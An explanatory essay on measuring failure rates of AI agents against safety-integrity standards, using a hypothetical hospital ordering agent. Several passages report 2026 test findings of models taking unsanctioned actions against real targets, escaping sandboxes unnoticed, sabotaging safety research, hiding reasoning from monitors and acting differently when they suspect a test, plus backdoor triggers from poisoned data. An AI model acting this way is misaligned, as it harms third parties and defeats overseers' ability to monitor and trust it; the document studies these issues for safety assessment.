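λ = N × d ÷ (e × T)

where N is the number of faults at the start of the test and e is about 2.718.

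Suppose a program is tested for 1,060 hours and has a single fault, which developers fix the first time it appears. A fault that causes a failure every hour will almost certainly appear and be fixed during the test. One that causes a failure every million hours will probably survive, but it adds almost nothing to the failure rate. The fault that adds most to the expected failure rate after the test is one that causes a failure every 1,060 hours. It has a 37% chance (1 ÷ e) of surviving the test, so on average it contributes 0.37 ÷ 1,060 failures per hour, or one in about 2,880 hours. Two such faults would contribute twice as much.

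These figures come from a real project that Bishop does not name. The developers wrote 200,000 lines of code using a process that complied with SIL 1. They found 800 faults, 25 of them dangerous. Bishop's team estimated from the trend in discoveries that 20 to 40 faults remained when operational testing began, including one or two dangerous ones. The final test lasted 1,060 hours.

| | Worst case predicted | In 3,000 hours of later use | SIL 1 target |
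|---|---|---|---|
| Hours between failures of any kind | 72 to 144 | About 430 | – |
| Hours between dangerous failures | 1,440 to 2,880 | No dangerous failure | 100,000 or more |

The predicted rate of dangerous failures is at least 35 times the SIL 1 limit. The later record does not show whether the software was that poor, since a program that met SIL 1 would also be likely to run for 3,000 hours without a dangerous failure. But Bishop cites empirical arguments that the true rate is unlikely to be more than ten times better than the worst case, which would still mean at least one dangerous failure every 28,800 hours. The system was acceptable anyway because other protections limited the consequences.

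One project is weak evidence, although Bishop says its figures are fairly typical of SIL 1 work. His calculation suggests that a smaller program would have helped. With the same process, programs of 10,000 lines might have had an average of about 0.05 dangerous faults left at release, so roughly one in twenty would contain a dangerous fault. After 10,000 hours of testing, SIL 1 allows an average of 0.27, which means at least a 73% chance that the program has no dangerous fault. SIL 4 would require a 99.97% chance. Each higher level requires developers to cut dangerous faults by a factor of ten, and Bishop wants the standard to explain how its recommended methods could do so.

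### Why a design fault can still have a rate

Bishop's formula gives design faults a failure rate, which the early guidelines had tried to avoid. The justification is that a program's inputs vary. The valve program fails whenever two sensors report together, so if that happens about once in 10,000 hours at a particular plant, the program fails there at the same rate. Engineers call the pattern of inputs a program receives in use its operational profile.

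The rate therefore describes a program together with its use. If the plant replaces its sensors with faster ones, the reports may coincide every day, and the old figure no longer applies even though the program is unchanged. This is why Bishop's formula assumes that the profile stays the same.

Because inputs vary, a software failure rate has a clear meaning, which answers part of Khlaaf's objection to measuring software as though it failed at random. But the rate does not explain the failures. An engineer who knows only that the valve program fails once in 10,000 hours has no reason to suspect that sensor timing is the cause.

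### What changes when behaviour is learned

The inputs to a trained model vary too, so a model also has a failure rate for a given pattern of use. Bishop's bound is much harder to apply to a model, because it treats faults as separate items that developers can count and remove one at a time. Suppose the hospital's medicine-ordering agent confuses two drugs with similar names, and its developer retrains it on thousands of examples that distinguish them. According to ISO/IEC, training data added to reduce one risk can weaken the measures against other risks. The retrained agent might mistake a weekly dose for a daily one. It is in effect a new program, so the hours of testing on the old version no longer count in full towards T.

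Khlaaf sees two main limitations in applying software safety methods to AI. The first is that the tolerable risk for a given hazard is hard to determine, because machine-learning models fail in new and unpredictable ways that nobody can quantify as they could a control system's failures. This overstates the difficulty of setting the target, since a regulator can limit how often fatal overdoses may happen without knowing how often the agent will cause one. The problem comes when an analyst needs to estimate the agent's actual rate to compare with that limit, or when the model causes a kind of harm that nobody thought to list.

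Khlaaf's second limit concerns rigour in development, because many of the techniques that give engineers confidence in ordinary software do not carry over to trained models. Examples are static analysis, which examines code without running it, and formal verification, which proves mathematically that a program meets its specification. Even if equivalents existed, they would depend on engineers being able to determine what a system does by how they design it, but engineers design only how a model learns, which does not determine what it will learn.

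If a programmer writes a rule that blocks any dose above 10 milligrams, a reviewer can find the line and check whether the limit is 10 or 100. To teach a neural network the same rule, a developer chooses examples and a training method. Training produces a large set of numbers, with no line containing the rule for a reviewer to check. The code around the model still needs the usual rigour, and Khlaaf mentions a coding error that produced an invalid number and caused uncontrolled acceleration. But even if that code has no errors, the model it trains can learn the wrong dose limit.

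### What could take the place of rigour

ISO/IEC describes two general ways to gain confidence in a trained model. Assessors can analyse the finished model to find out what it has learned, or they can examine how its developers built it. Each ordinary software practice has a rough counterpart for trained models.

| Practice for ordinary software | Counterpart for a trained model | What remains uncertain |
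|---|---|---|
| Write a specification | Match each hazard to training and test data | What the model does in cases the data leave out |
| Review the code | Use interpretability methods to study the model's internal workings | Whether the explanation is complete and correct |
| Control the development process | Audit the data, labels and training steps | Whether training produced the intended behaviour |
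| Retest the parts a change affects | Retest the whole model after retraining | Whether the tests cover every behaviour that changed |

Data records are the most developed of these. For each hazard, ISO/IEC suggests checking that the data include it, cover its reasonable variations and contain enough examples, and that the model's answers stay the same when an input changes in ways that should not matter. If the hazard for the medicine-ordering agent is an overdose, the data would need examples caused by misplaced decimal points, wrong body weights and duplicated orders. The agent should also give the same answer whether a doctor writes "micrograms" or "mcg". Khlaaf similarly wants formal methods to extend to data lineage, the record of where data came from and how people changed them.

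Interpretability comes closest to replacing code review. If people could fully explain a model's behaviour, ISO/IEC would allow developers to treat it like conventional software. A full explanation is feasible for a simple formula whose parameters an engineer chose by hand, but complex neural networks may not represent knowledge in a way that matches human reasoning. ISO/IEC also warns that a system's account of its decisions may be clear and coherent but inaccurate or incomplete. An assessor would need to test the explanation, for example by using it to predict the model's answers to new orders.

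A training audit can catch problems that ordinary tests miss. An attacker who tampers with the training data can make a model behave correctly on normal test cases and fail only when a particular trigger appears. An auditor who traces the data to their sources might find the tampering without knowing the trigger. ISO/IEC also suggests examining how each step of the training process could introduce bias or other limitations.

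There are good reasons to expect these measures to help, but the ISO/IEC guidance on checking data and models gives no measured reduction in failure rates for any of them. It says that the effectiveness of such methods differs between applications, and that even a well-designed data set does not guarantee the intended behaviour. Bishop's criticism that the link between methods and failure rates is missing therefore applies here too, and there is less experience to rely on instead.

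Developers could test the link directly by training two copies of a small model that differ only in whether anyone checked the data against a list of hazards, then giving both the same 10,000 dangerous orders. If the model with unchecked data missed 40 and the other missed eight, the check would have cut missed overdoses by a factor of five, half the factor Bishop's calculation requires for one step in SIL. These figures are invented, and a result from a small model might not hold for a large one that is too expensive to train twice. Still, the experiment is easier than its equivalent in ordinary software, where a company would have to pay two teams to write the same program.

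### AI in the third edition of IEC 61508

The third edition of the standard has been slow to arrive. Ladkin (2022) reported in *IEC 61508 Committee Draft of Edition 3 published* that a first draft was released that autumn. IEC put a later draft of the software part to a vote in early 2025. Some catalogues listed publication dates in September 2026, but IEC did not close the final vote on the general requirements and the software part until 13 November. Both parts were still in development in mid-November, so the 61508 Association's date of early 2027 looks more realistic.

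The new edition will distinguish more clearly between the SIL that a function requires and the "systematic capability" that its developers achieve. Bishop asked for separate terms in 2005. The change should make it harder to confuse a target with a development grade, but it does not show how often software of a given grade fails.

For AI, the 2025 draft of IEC's general requirements refers to three software technology classes. The 2024 technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 explains these classes.

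| Class | Meaning | Position in the 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|
| I | Developers can use existing functional safety standards | Covered |
| II | Existing standards are not enough, but additional methods can achieve the necessary risk reduction | Covered in combination with TS 22440 |
| III | No known methods can achieve sufficient risk reduction | Not listed as covered, though SILs can apply to the hardware that runs the software |

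TS 22440 is a three-part technical specification meant to supply the additional requirements for class II. *Artificial intelligence*, a project description from the German standards body DIN, says the first part will contain requirements for use alongside existing functional safety standards. BSI's *New Work Item Proposal* describes the second part as guidance. The third will give examples, and ISO/IEC was still collecting comments on its draft in April 2026.

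Parts of the same AI system can belong to different classes. ISO/IEC puts the software libraries that run a neural network in class I, because reviewers can check them like any other code, and says the deep-learning model more likely belongs in class II or III. The choice between those two depends on whether anyone can identify methods that would reduce the risk enough. A small network that recognises a hand near a machine may qualify for class II if its developers can describe and test the relevant situations. A general-purpose language model is much less likely to qualify, because its users can ask it almost anything.

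The consequences also depend on how a system uses the model. ISO/IEC's usage levels run from A, where the AI is part of the safety system, to D, where it is so well separated that it cannot affect a safety function. According to the report, no adequate set of methods is known for class III at any level except D. The report's example of level C is an AI technique that changes how often a safety system has to act. The hospital's agent fits level C because each dangerous order it places is a demand on the pharmacy's dose limit. If the agent's model is in class III, the hospital would have to keep it out of the safety function and also show that the dose limit can cope with however many dangerous orders the agent places. The report gives no established method for bounding that number.

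## Defining and counting failures of behaviour

The hospital can estimate how often its agent will place dangerous orders by dividing the number the agent has already placed by the amount of work it has done. Both numbers are easy to get for a valve, because it either closes or doesn't, and the plant's log shows its hours in service. For an agent, people can disagree about both numbers, so the estimated failure rate can change by a factor of a thousand without any change in the agent.

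### What counts as a failure

Suppose pharmacists review 10,000 of the agent's orders and find 400 that break a hospital rule, mostly by naming an expensive brand when a cheaper equivalent is in stock. Thirty of these need correcting before a nurse gives the drug, and two of the thirty could kill the patient. The failure rate is 4%, 0.3% or 0.02%, depending on the definition. A limit on fatal overdoses applies only to the last figure, so the hospital has to sort failures by severity before it counts them.

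Some requirements are also unwritten. Suppose a doctor signs for a sedative, but a nurse has noted in the record that the patient has become hard to wake. No rule requires the agent to read nursing notes. One pharmacist calls the order a failure because a competent colleague would have phoned the doctor, while another says that the agent did what the doctor had signed for. Carmakers deal with such gaps under ISO 21448, which covers harm from an incomplete specification even when nothing has malfunctioned. But the two pharmacists would still have to agree on what the missing rule should require.

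Percentages can make agreement about rare failures look better than it is. If two pharmacists each flag ten of the 10,000 orders, with five in common, they agree on 99.9% of all orders but on only a third of the 15 that either of them flagged.

The same difficulty arose in practice in 2026, when the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, asked the AI model Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated computer network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model took "unsanctioned actions" that affected real people and organisations. "Unsanctioned" here means beyond the intended scope of the test, so somebody had to judge what AISI had intended.

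Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, studied the most serious action, an attempt to attack real people through software they relied on. In simulated repeats of the test, the model often gave invalid reasons for believing that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Excusing actions based on a mistaken belief would lower the count of failures. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. A safety target needs the same rule, because a mistaken belief does not reduce the harm.

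### Judges that make mistakes

Pharmacists cannot read millions of outputs, so developers often use another AI model as the judge. Suppose one output in 100,000 is dangerous, and the judge catches 90% of the dangerous outputs but also flags 1% of the harmless ones. In a million outputs, the results would be roughly as follows.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 9 | 1 | 10 |
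| Harmless | 10,000 | 989,990 | 999,990 |

Fewer than one flag in 1,000 is correct. A developer who treated every flag as a failure would report a failure rate of 1%, a thousand times too high. If pharmacists spent two minutes on each flagged output, they would need about 330 hours to find the nine dangerous ones.

Testers could instead subtract the false alarms they expect, but they would need to know the judge's false-alarm rate almost exactly. If they believed it was 0.99% when it was really 1%, they would estimate 12 dangerous outputs in 100,000 instead of one. If they believed it was 1.01%, their estimate would be below zero.

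A second judge could recheck the flagged outputs. If it also had a false-alarm rate of 1%, and its mistakes were unrelated to the first judge's, only about 100 false alarms would remain, which a pharmacist could read in an afternoon. But if the judges were similar models, the same odd wording might mislead both.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a two-stage search of this kind for cases in which the company's models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computers during cybersecurity tests. A first scan of about 481 million transcripts flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Anthropic's Claude model then reviewed those. The search found four incidents, all already known to Anthropic, and no others as severe. An earlier, much narrower search had found only three because it left out a set of transcripts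 in which models also had internet access.

Missed failures are harder to estimate than false alarms, because nobody has a complete list of them. AISI built a monitor to detect cheating in its evaluations and refined it several times to reduce false alarms. It then estimated how much cheating the monitor missed by running it on examples that people had found by hand. AISI treats the monitor's counts of cheating as lower bounds. The examples people found are probably easier to spot than the rest, so the monitor may miss more cheating than this check suggests.

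### Choosing the denominator

In the earlier example, an agent places 40 high-risk orders a day on one ward and gets one in 10,000 dangerously wrong. Suppose it also produces 25 outputs for each order as it reads records and checks stock, the ward treats 2,000 patients a year, and 500 wards use the agent.

| Unit | Frequency of dangerous orders |
|---|---|
| Per output | 1 in 250,000 |
| Per order | 1 in 10,000 |
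| Per hour on one ward | 1 in 6,000 |
| Per patient | 1 in 1,400 |
| Per ward | About three every two years |
| Across all 500 wards | Two a day |

The hospital should choose the unit that matches its target, not the one that makes the agent look safest or most dangerous. A limit on each patient's risk calls for a rate per patient, while the designer of the pharmacy's dose limit needs to know how many dangerous orders arrive each year. The rate per output is a poor choice for either purpose, because it would halve if an update made the agent take 50 steps per order instead of 25, even though patients would be no safer.

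The denominator also depends on which cases the analyst includes. Anthropic's four incidents in 481 million transcripts give a rate of one in 120 million, but in most of those transcripts the model had no chance to break into a real computer. The narrower search found three incidents in about 141,000 transcripts where Anthropic thought the model could have had internet access. That rate is one in 47,000, about 2,500 times as high.

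Refusals can have a similar effect. AISI instructed models to try to escape from a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a model can reach, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the tests, says Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped the weakest sandbox without setting off an alarm in 45% of attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The 45% excludes refusals, and the model refused in 64% of all its test episodes. If it refused equally often in the weakest sandbox, it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all episodes there. The 45% figure is more useful for judging the monitor, and the 16% figure for estimating how often a person who asks for an escape will get one.

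An agent that succeeds in 80% of runs may always solve the same 80% of tasks and fail the rest. Or it may have an 80% chance on every task, in which case it succeeds five times in a row on only a third of them (0.8⁵ = 0.33). Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times because an average success rate doesn't show this difference. A hospital can keep the first agent away from the kinds of order it gets wrong, but it can't do that with the second, which might fail on any order.

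### Accuracy and hazard rates

Engineers at the train manufacturer Alstom compare model accuracy with the hourly limits of the SILs in *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence*. To convert one into the other, they would need to know how often a wrong answer could cause harm. For an obstacle detector on a train,

dangerous misses per hour = obstacles on the track per hour × share of obstacles missed

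Suppose the detector misses 1% of obstacles wherever it is installed. On a fenced metro line where an obstacle appears once in 20,000 hours, it misses 5 × 10⁻⁷ obstacles per hour, which is in the SIL 2 range. On a tram route through city streets, where one appears every 20 hours, it misses 5 × 10⁻⁴ per hour, or 50 times the limit for SIL 1.

A detector's overall accuracy may not show what share of obstacles it misses. If 99.9% of test images show a clear track, a detector that always reports a clear track is 99.9% accurate and misses every obstacle. The Alstom engineers may well be right that current models cannot meet the strictest levels, but accuracy figures alone cannot establish that.

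### Rates in scenarios built to provoke failure

Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reported on tests in which Anthropic deliberately weakened a sandbox and measured the share of scenarios in which a model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox. These tests differ enough in design from AISI's two tests that the results shouldn't be put on one scale.

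| Test | What the testers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's weakened sandbox | Scenarios in which the model used outside credentials or files | Mythos 5.2: 3.1%; Opus 5.5: 3.3%; Mythos 5: 39% |
| AISI's cybersecurity task, with internet access on and safeguards off | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Mythos 5: 9 of 43 (21%) |
| AISI's escape test, with instructions to escape and safeguards off | Attempts carried out that succeeded without an alarm | Mythos 5.2: 45%; earlier models: under 15% |

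Mythos 5.2 has both the lowest and highest figures in the table. The 3.1% measures how often it crossed a boundary that the testers had left weak, and the 45% measures how well it could avoid detection when they told it to escape.

None of these figures is a failure rate in ordinary use. To convert the 3.1% into one, an analyst would need to know how often real tasks resemble the scenarios. If one task in 10,000 did, the model would use outside credentials or files in about three tasks in a million, compared with about three in 1,000 if one task in ten did. The analyst would also have to add failures of kinds that the scenarios did not include.

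Provocative scenarios are better for comparing models. The fall from 39% to 3.1% under the same test is more than tenfold and is good evidence of improvement in that kind of situation. The gap between 3.1% and 3.3% could easily be chance, depending on how many scenarios Anthropic ran. Even a large difference may not extend to other situations. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models sabotage safety research when placed as research assistants in a simulated AI company. In tests of sabotage, AISI found that one model, Mythos Preview, continued sabotage at about twice the rate of an older one. AISI cautioned that it had tried only a limited number of scenarios and that the models might recognise a test.

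### Hidden failures and suspicion of tests

Reliability engineers distinguish evident failures, which operators notice during normal operation, from hidden failures, which they do not. MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, an essay by a former ExxonMobil engineer, gives a flat tyre on a moving car as an example of an evident failure and a flat spare in the boot as an example of a hidden one. A seized shut-off valve is another hidden failure.

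An AI agent's failures can be hidden too. If it skips an allergy check and the patient has no allergies, nobody notices. An agent that can tell when it may be wrong makes more of its failures evident. If it gets one order in 1,000 wrong but asks a pharmacist to check nine out of ten of those, only one order in 10,000 is wrong and goes through without a warning.

Developers test whether a model deceives people when it has something to gain. The essay warns that training the model to pass those tests may teach it to recognise tests and deceive more skilfully, rather than to be honest. The measured failure rate would then fall, and the remaining failures would become harder to see.

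Unlike a valve, a model might behave differently because it is being watched. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an evaluation in 96% of episodes. The model did not necessarily conclude that it was being tested, or behave differently, in all of those episodes. Because the figure comes from a test, it also does not show how often the model has the same suspicion in ordinary use.

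Anthropic's measure is closer to an effect on behaviour. An investigator uses interpretability tools to examine the model's internal workings during a simulated audit, and a judge decides whether awareness of a test shaped one of the model's substantive choices. The forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that the judge found this in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5, but objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction.

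Researchers have edited the written reasoning of earlier models to measure how thoughts about being in a test affect covert misbehaviour. According to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights September 25*, a research digest, removing such thoughts raised the rate of covert misbehaviour from 13.2% to 24.2%, and adding them lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%.

To see how much a model's suspicion of being tested could distort a count, suppose it misbehaves in 0.1% of tasks when it suspects a test and in 1% when it does not. Suppose also that it suspects a test in 96% of test tasks but only 5% of real ones.

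Rate in tests: 0.96 × 0.1% + 0.04 × 1% = 0.14%

Rate in use: 0.05 × 0.1% + 0.95 × 1% = 0.96%

The true rate in use is seven times the measured one. More testing of the same kind would only make the wrong figure more precise. The error can also go the other way, because a model may attack more freely when it believes its targets are simulated. Until developers can measure how recognising a test changes each model's behaviour, a low rate in tests that the model probably recognised is weak evidence of a low rate in use.

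### Counting failures in real use

One reply is to count failures by monitoring the agent at work. Its tasks then come in the proportions found in real use, and it has less reason to suspect a test. A widely used model also completes more tasks in a day than testers could write in a year. Monitoring could therefore gradually supply the frequency statistics that AI lacks. Discussing Anthropic's first report on the risk of sabotage by one of its models, Bowman (2025) writes in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* that safety cases in related fields rest on decades of such statistics, and that AI has nothing comparable yet.

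Bowman also describes practical obstacles, including privacy, infrastructure and response time. For example, a hospital may refuse to let the developer read patient records, so the developer never sees the orders that went wrong. Failures also have to happen before anyone can count them, which is acceptable for late deliveries of bandages but not for fatal overdoses.

Monitors may also become less effective as models improve. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, some of them faster than AISI had expected. One is that models usually write out their reasoning on hard problems, so a monitor can read it. 凤凰网科技 reports that, without writing out its working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The previous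 best was about six minutes. OpenAI also found that its agents wrote much less reasoning when it told them a monitor was watching. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially for misbehaviour that is hard to hide or needs long reasoning.

The hospital can reduce its dependence on a monitor by having pharmacists check a random sample of the orders that the monitor did not flag. If they check one in 100 and find one dangerous order, the best estimate is that the monitor missed about 100. Finding none is reassuring only if the sample is large enough.

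The pharmacy's dose limit provides a count that needs no judge. The software can record each order the limit blocks, so the hospital can learn how often the agent tries to order an overdose without waiting for a patient to receive one. The record will not include orders for the wrong drug at a normal dose, so the hospital has to find those another way.

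## How much testing a low failure rate requires

Suppose the pharmacists agree on what counts as a dangerous order, and the agent then completes 3,000 realistic test orders without placing a dangerous one. This rules out a high failure rate, but doesn't show that the rate is zero. If the agent got one order in 100 dangerously wrong, the chance of 3,000 safe orders in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰⁰, or less than one in ten trillion.

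In general, if each trial has a probability p of failure and the trials are independent, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers usually look for the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 3,000 orders without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the agent's failure probability is about 1 in 1,000. The rule also works for hours of operation, and it gives the least testing that could support each SIL.

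| SIL | Highest PFD allowed | Faultless demands needed | Highest hourly rate allowed | Faultless operation needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 30 | 10⁻⁵ | 34 years |
| 2 | 0.01 | 300 | 10⁻⁶ | 340 years |
| 3 | 0.001 | 3,000 | 10⁻⁷ | 3,400 years |
| 4 | 0.0001 | 30,000 | 10⁻⁸ | 34,000 years |

A single failure during the test raises these figures by more than half. A system also has to be much better than the limit to have a good chance of passing. An agent that fails on average once in 3,000 orders is three times better than a limit of 1 in 1,000, yet it has only a 37% chance of completing 3,000 orders without a failure. For a 90% chance, it would have to fail no more than once in about 28,500 orders.

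The 95% means that an agent worse than the limit would have at most a 5% chance of passing. It is not the probability that an agent meets the limit. If a hospital tested 100 agents that were all slightly worse than the limit, about five would pass, even though none of them met it.

### Why testing cannot confirm the strictest targets

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 NASA paper by Butler and Finelli, considers an aircraft system that may fail only once in a billion ten-hour flights. A system that just met this target would run for 1.14 million years on average before its first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would cut the average wait for a first failure to 114 years, but such systems were so expensive that engineers could rarely test more than ten.

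Testing can still take too long when developers fix each fault as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli analyse, a program's failure probability per input fell from 98% to less than 0.1% over six versions. If the trend continued, the developers would reach the aircraft target after removing 23 faults, but finding the last of these would take about 340,000 years.

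Separate teams could instead write three versions of the program, and the system could follow the majority. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures are independent, any two versions will fail together about once in 10 billion hours. There are three possible pairs, so the system will fail about once in 3.3 billion hours. But if joint failures really happen once in 10 million hours, a century of testing would probably still show none, and engineers who assumed independence would believe the system to be about 330 times safer than it is.

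Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that act rarely but can complete a test quickly. A flight computer handles ten or more inputs a second, so a test takes about as long as the flight. If a system acts once a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, about 16 days of testing could show that it meets the same target.

*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) reaches a similar conclusion using Bayesian statistics. It shows that if an assessor starts with no opinion and sees a program run for t hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another t hours without failing is one half. An even chance of a billion faultless hours therefore requires a billion faultless hours of testing. An assessor who concludes from only 1,000 hours of testing that the program has an even chance of lasting a million hours must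 have believed nearly the same thing before the test began.

The developer's past record adds only limited confidence. If a company has met such a target in all of its n previous projects, and the assessor had no earlier opinion of its methods, the probability that the next project will meet it is (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2). Eight successes in eight projects give a probability of 90%, assuming the new project resembles the old ones.

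Fixing faults also brings diminishing returns, because the faults that cause failures most often tend to show up first. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini describe, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Any fix might introduce a worse fault than the one it removed.

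Software can still be extremely reliable. American telephone switches reportedly met a limit of three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage in 1990, and engineers knew this from the records of many switches in service. It is difficult to know that a system is this reliable before anyone depends on it.

Civil aviation responded by requiring good development practice instead of setting a numerical target for software errors. Littlewood and Strigini object that regulators were demanding a very low failure probability and then accepting evidence that could not establish it. IEC 61508 has a similar tension. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, it highly recommends statistical testing of software at SIL 4 but recognises that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

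Littlewood and Strigini suggest designing the rest of the system so that it doesn't need ultra-reliable software. British guidelines for nuclear power, for example, did not let designers assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. A plant that needed more protection had to get it from separate safety mechanisms. Supporting a claim of one failure in 10,000 demands takes 30,000 demands without a failure, which is feasible if engineers can simulate the demands.

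### What prior evidence adds

American drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. By the rule of three, a driverless fleet would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show that it was at least as safe, as the RAND Corporation calculated in its 2016 report *Driving to Safety*. A hundred cars averaging 25 miles an hour, day and night, would take twelve and a half years. RAND estimated that showing the fleet was 20% safer than human drivers, with some deaths during testing, would take about 5 billion miles, or more than two centuries for the same cars. Werling and colleagues call this problem the "Approval Trap".

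Engineers usually know something about a car before it goes on the road, and Bayesian statistics can use that knowledge. The usual method requires a probability for every possible failure rate, which few experts could justify. Conservative Bayesian inference requires much less. An assessor might say only that there is a 90% chance that the car is at least 100 times safer than a human driver. The method then uses whichever set of probabilities fits this statement and gives the least favourable answer.

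Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, work through this example. In the least favourable case, the other 10% of the probability belongs to a car that is only just worse than a human driver, since a much worse car would soon reveal itself. The odds in favour of the safe car start at 9 to 1 and must reach 19 to 1 for 95% confidence. Each mile without a death raises the odds slightly, and the distance needed is approximately

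n = ln(19 ÷ 9) ÷ p = 0.75 ÷ p

where p is the human death rate per mile. This comes to 69 million miles, a quarter of RAND's figure. If the assessor is only 10% confident at the start, the same method requires 476 million miles, which is more than RAND's figure.

Strong prior evidence can therefore make a moderate target much more practical to test. A very strict target remains impractical, because a quarter of the 34,000 years for SIL 4 is still 8,500 years. The method also cannot support a claim stricter than the assessor's original belief, however long the test. The benefit is also easily lost. By Zhao and colleagues' formula, one death would raise the required distance from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion, because the original belief allowed for the possibility that the car was almost perfect, and a death is extremely unlikely with such a car.

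The 90% figure also needs justification. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on simple safety subsystems that engineers can verify by conventional methods, such as one that stops the car. In the hospital, the pharmacy's dose limit could be such a subsystem.

*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) studies a monitor that can fail either by braking needlessly or by missing a hazard. It finds that if the log gives only the total number of failures across both kinds, an assessor can reach a dangerously optimistic conclusion even while trying to be conservative.

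### What driverless cars have shown so far

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's taxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in several American cities, almost the distance in RAND's first calculation. Waymo compares their crashes with those of human-driven passenger vehicles in the same cities. The comparison excludes motorways, gives more weight to the areas where the taxis drive most, and includes crashes regardless of fault. For injuries of any severity, Waymo also adjusts the human figure for crashes not reported to the police.

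| Outcome | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash with any injury | About 1,020 | About 180 | 82% fewer |
| Crash in which any airbag opened | About 440 | About 80 | 82% fewer |
| Crash with a serious injury or death | About 58 | About 3 | 95% fewer |
| Head-on crash in which any airbag opened | 13 | 9 | Not statistically significant |

*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026) reports a separate study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body. The study counted only crashes that a person would normally report to the police and found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer per mile than human drivers. Carrier Management (2026), an insurance news outlet, reports that the study compared 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless miles with the record of human drivers over 222 billion miles in the same places.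 Human drivers would have had about 200 crashes in 50 million miles, so chance cannot explain the difference.

These results are strong evidence that the cars cause fewer injuries where they currently operate. Deaths are still too rare to judge separately. At the national rate RAND used, human drivers would have had about three deaths in 271 million miles, so even a record with no deaths would fall just short of showing, with 95% confidence, that the cars' death rate is no higher. The national rate may also be wrong for city streets. The evidence on head-on crashes is also inconclusive, because a difference between 13 and 9 could easily be chance.

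Regulators also received most of this evidence after they had let the cars onto public roads. A gradual release can limit the harm while evidence is gathered. Salako and Muhammad describe "confidence bootstrapping", in which a company restricts the use of its cars at first and extends it as safe operation accumulates. The hospital could do the same by starting its agent on one ward. Littlewood and Strigini calculated that a system that has handled 10,000 orders without a fault has an even chance of handling another 10,000 without one. That may justify adding a second ward, but not 500.

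### Cheap trials for language models

A language model can go through trials much faster than a car can. At 40 high-risk orders a day, the ward would take more than two years to produce 30,000. If a simulated order takes ten seconds, 100 copies of the agent could complete 30,000 in under an hour. At a penny each, three million faultless orders would cost £30,000 and put the upper limit on the failure rate at one in a million. The agent is close to Butler and Finelli's exception because it can process orders much faster in a test than it does on the ward.

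Even cheap trials can become expensive if the target is strict enough. Suppose the regulator accepts one fatal overdose in 100,000 years on this ward, which is one in about 1.5 billion orders. Supporting the claim that the agent alone meets this target would take about 4.4 billion trials without a failure and cost £44 million. If the pharmacy's dose limit independently stops 999 out of 1,000 overdoses, the agent needs only 4.4 million trials, costing £44,000.

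In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a short article looking back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) say that faster computers have made very long simulated tests feasible. Doubts about the test itself then matter more, including doubts about whether the program that marks the answers is correct. If the judge of the agent's orders does not recognise an overdose written in an unfamiliar unit, three million passes are no evidence that the agent avoids such overdoses. The agent may also behave differently on the ward if it can tell when it is being tested.

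The trials must also differ enough from one another. A tester who writes 100 orders and rewords each 100 times has 10,000 trials. If the rewordings make no difference to the agent, the tester has effectively run only 100 trials, and the upper limit on the failure rate is 3% instead of 0.03%. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) extends conservative Bayesian inference to tests whose results may be related in this way.

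Testing can also miss errors concentrated in rare kinds of order. Suppose one order in 1,000 is for a premature baby, and the agent gets 5% of these dangerously wrong but makes no other dangerous errors. Its overall failure rate is 1 in 20,000. A realistic test of 30,000 orders would include about 30 for premature babies, and the agent would have a 21% chance of getting all of them right. If the hospital then moved the agent to its neonatal ward, one order in 20 would be dangerous.

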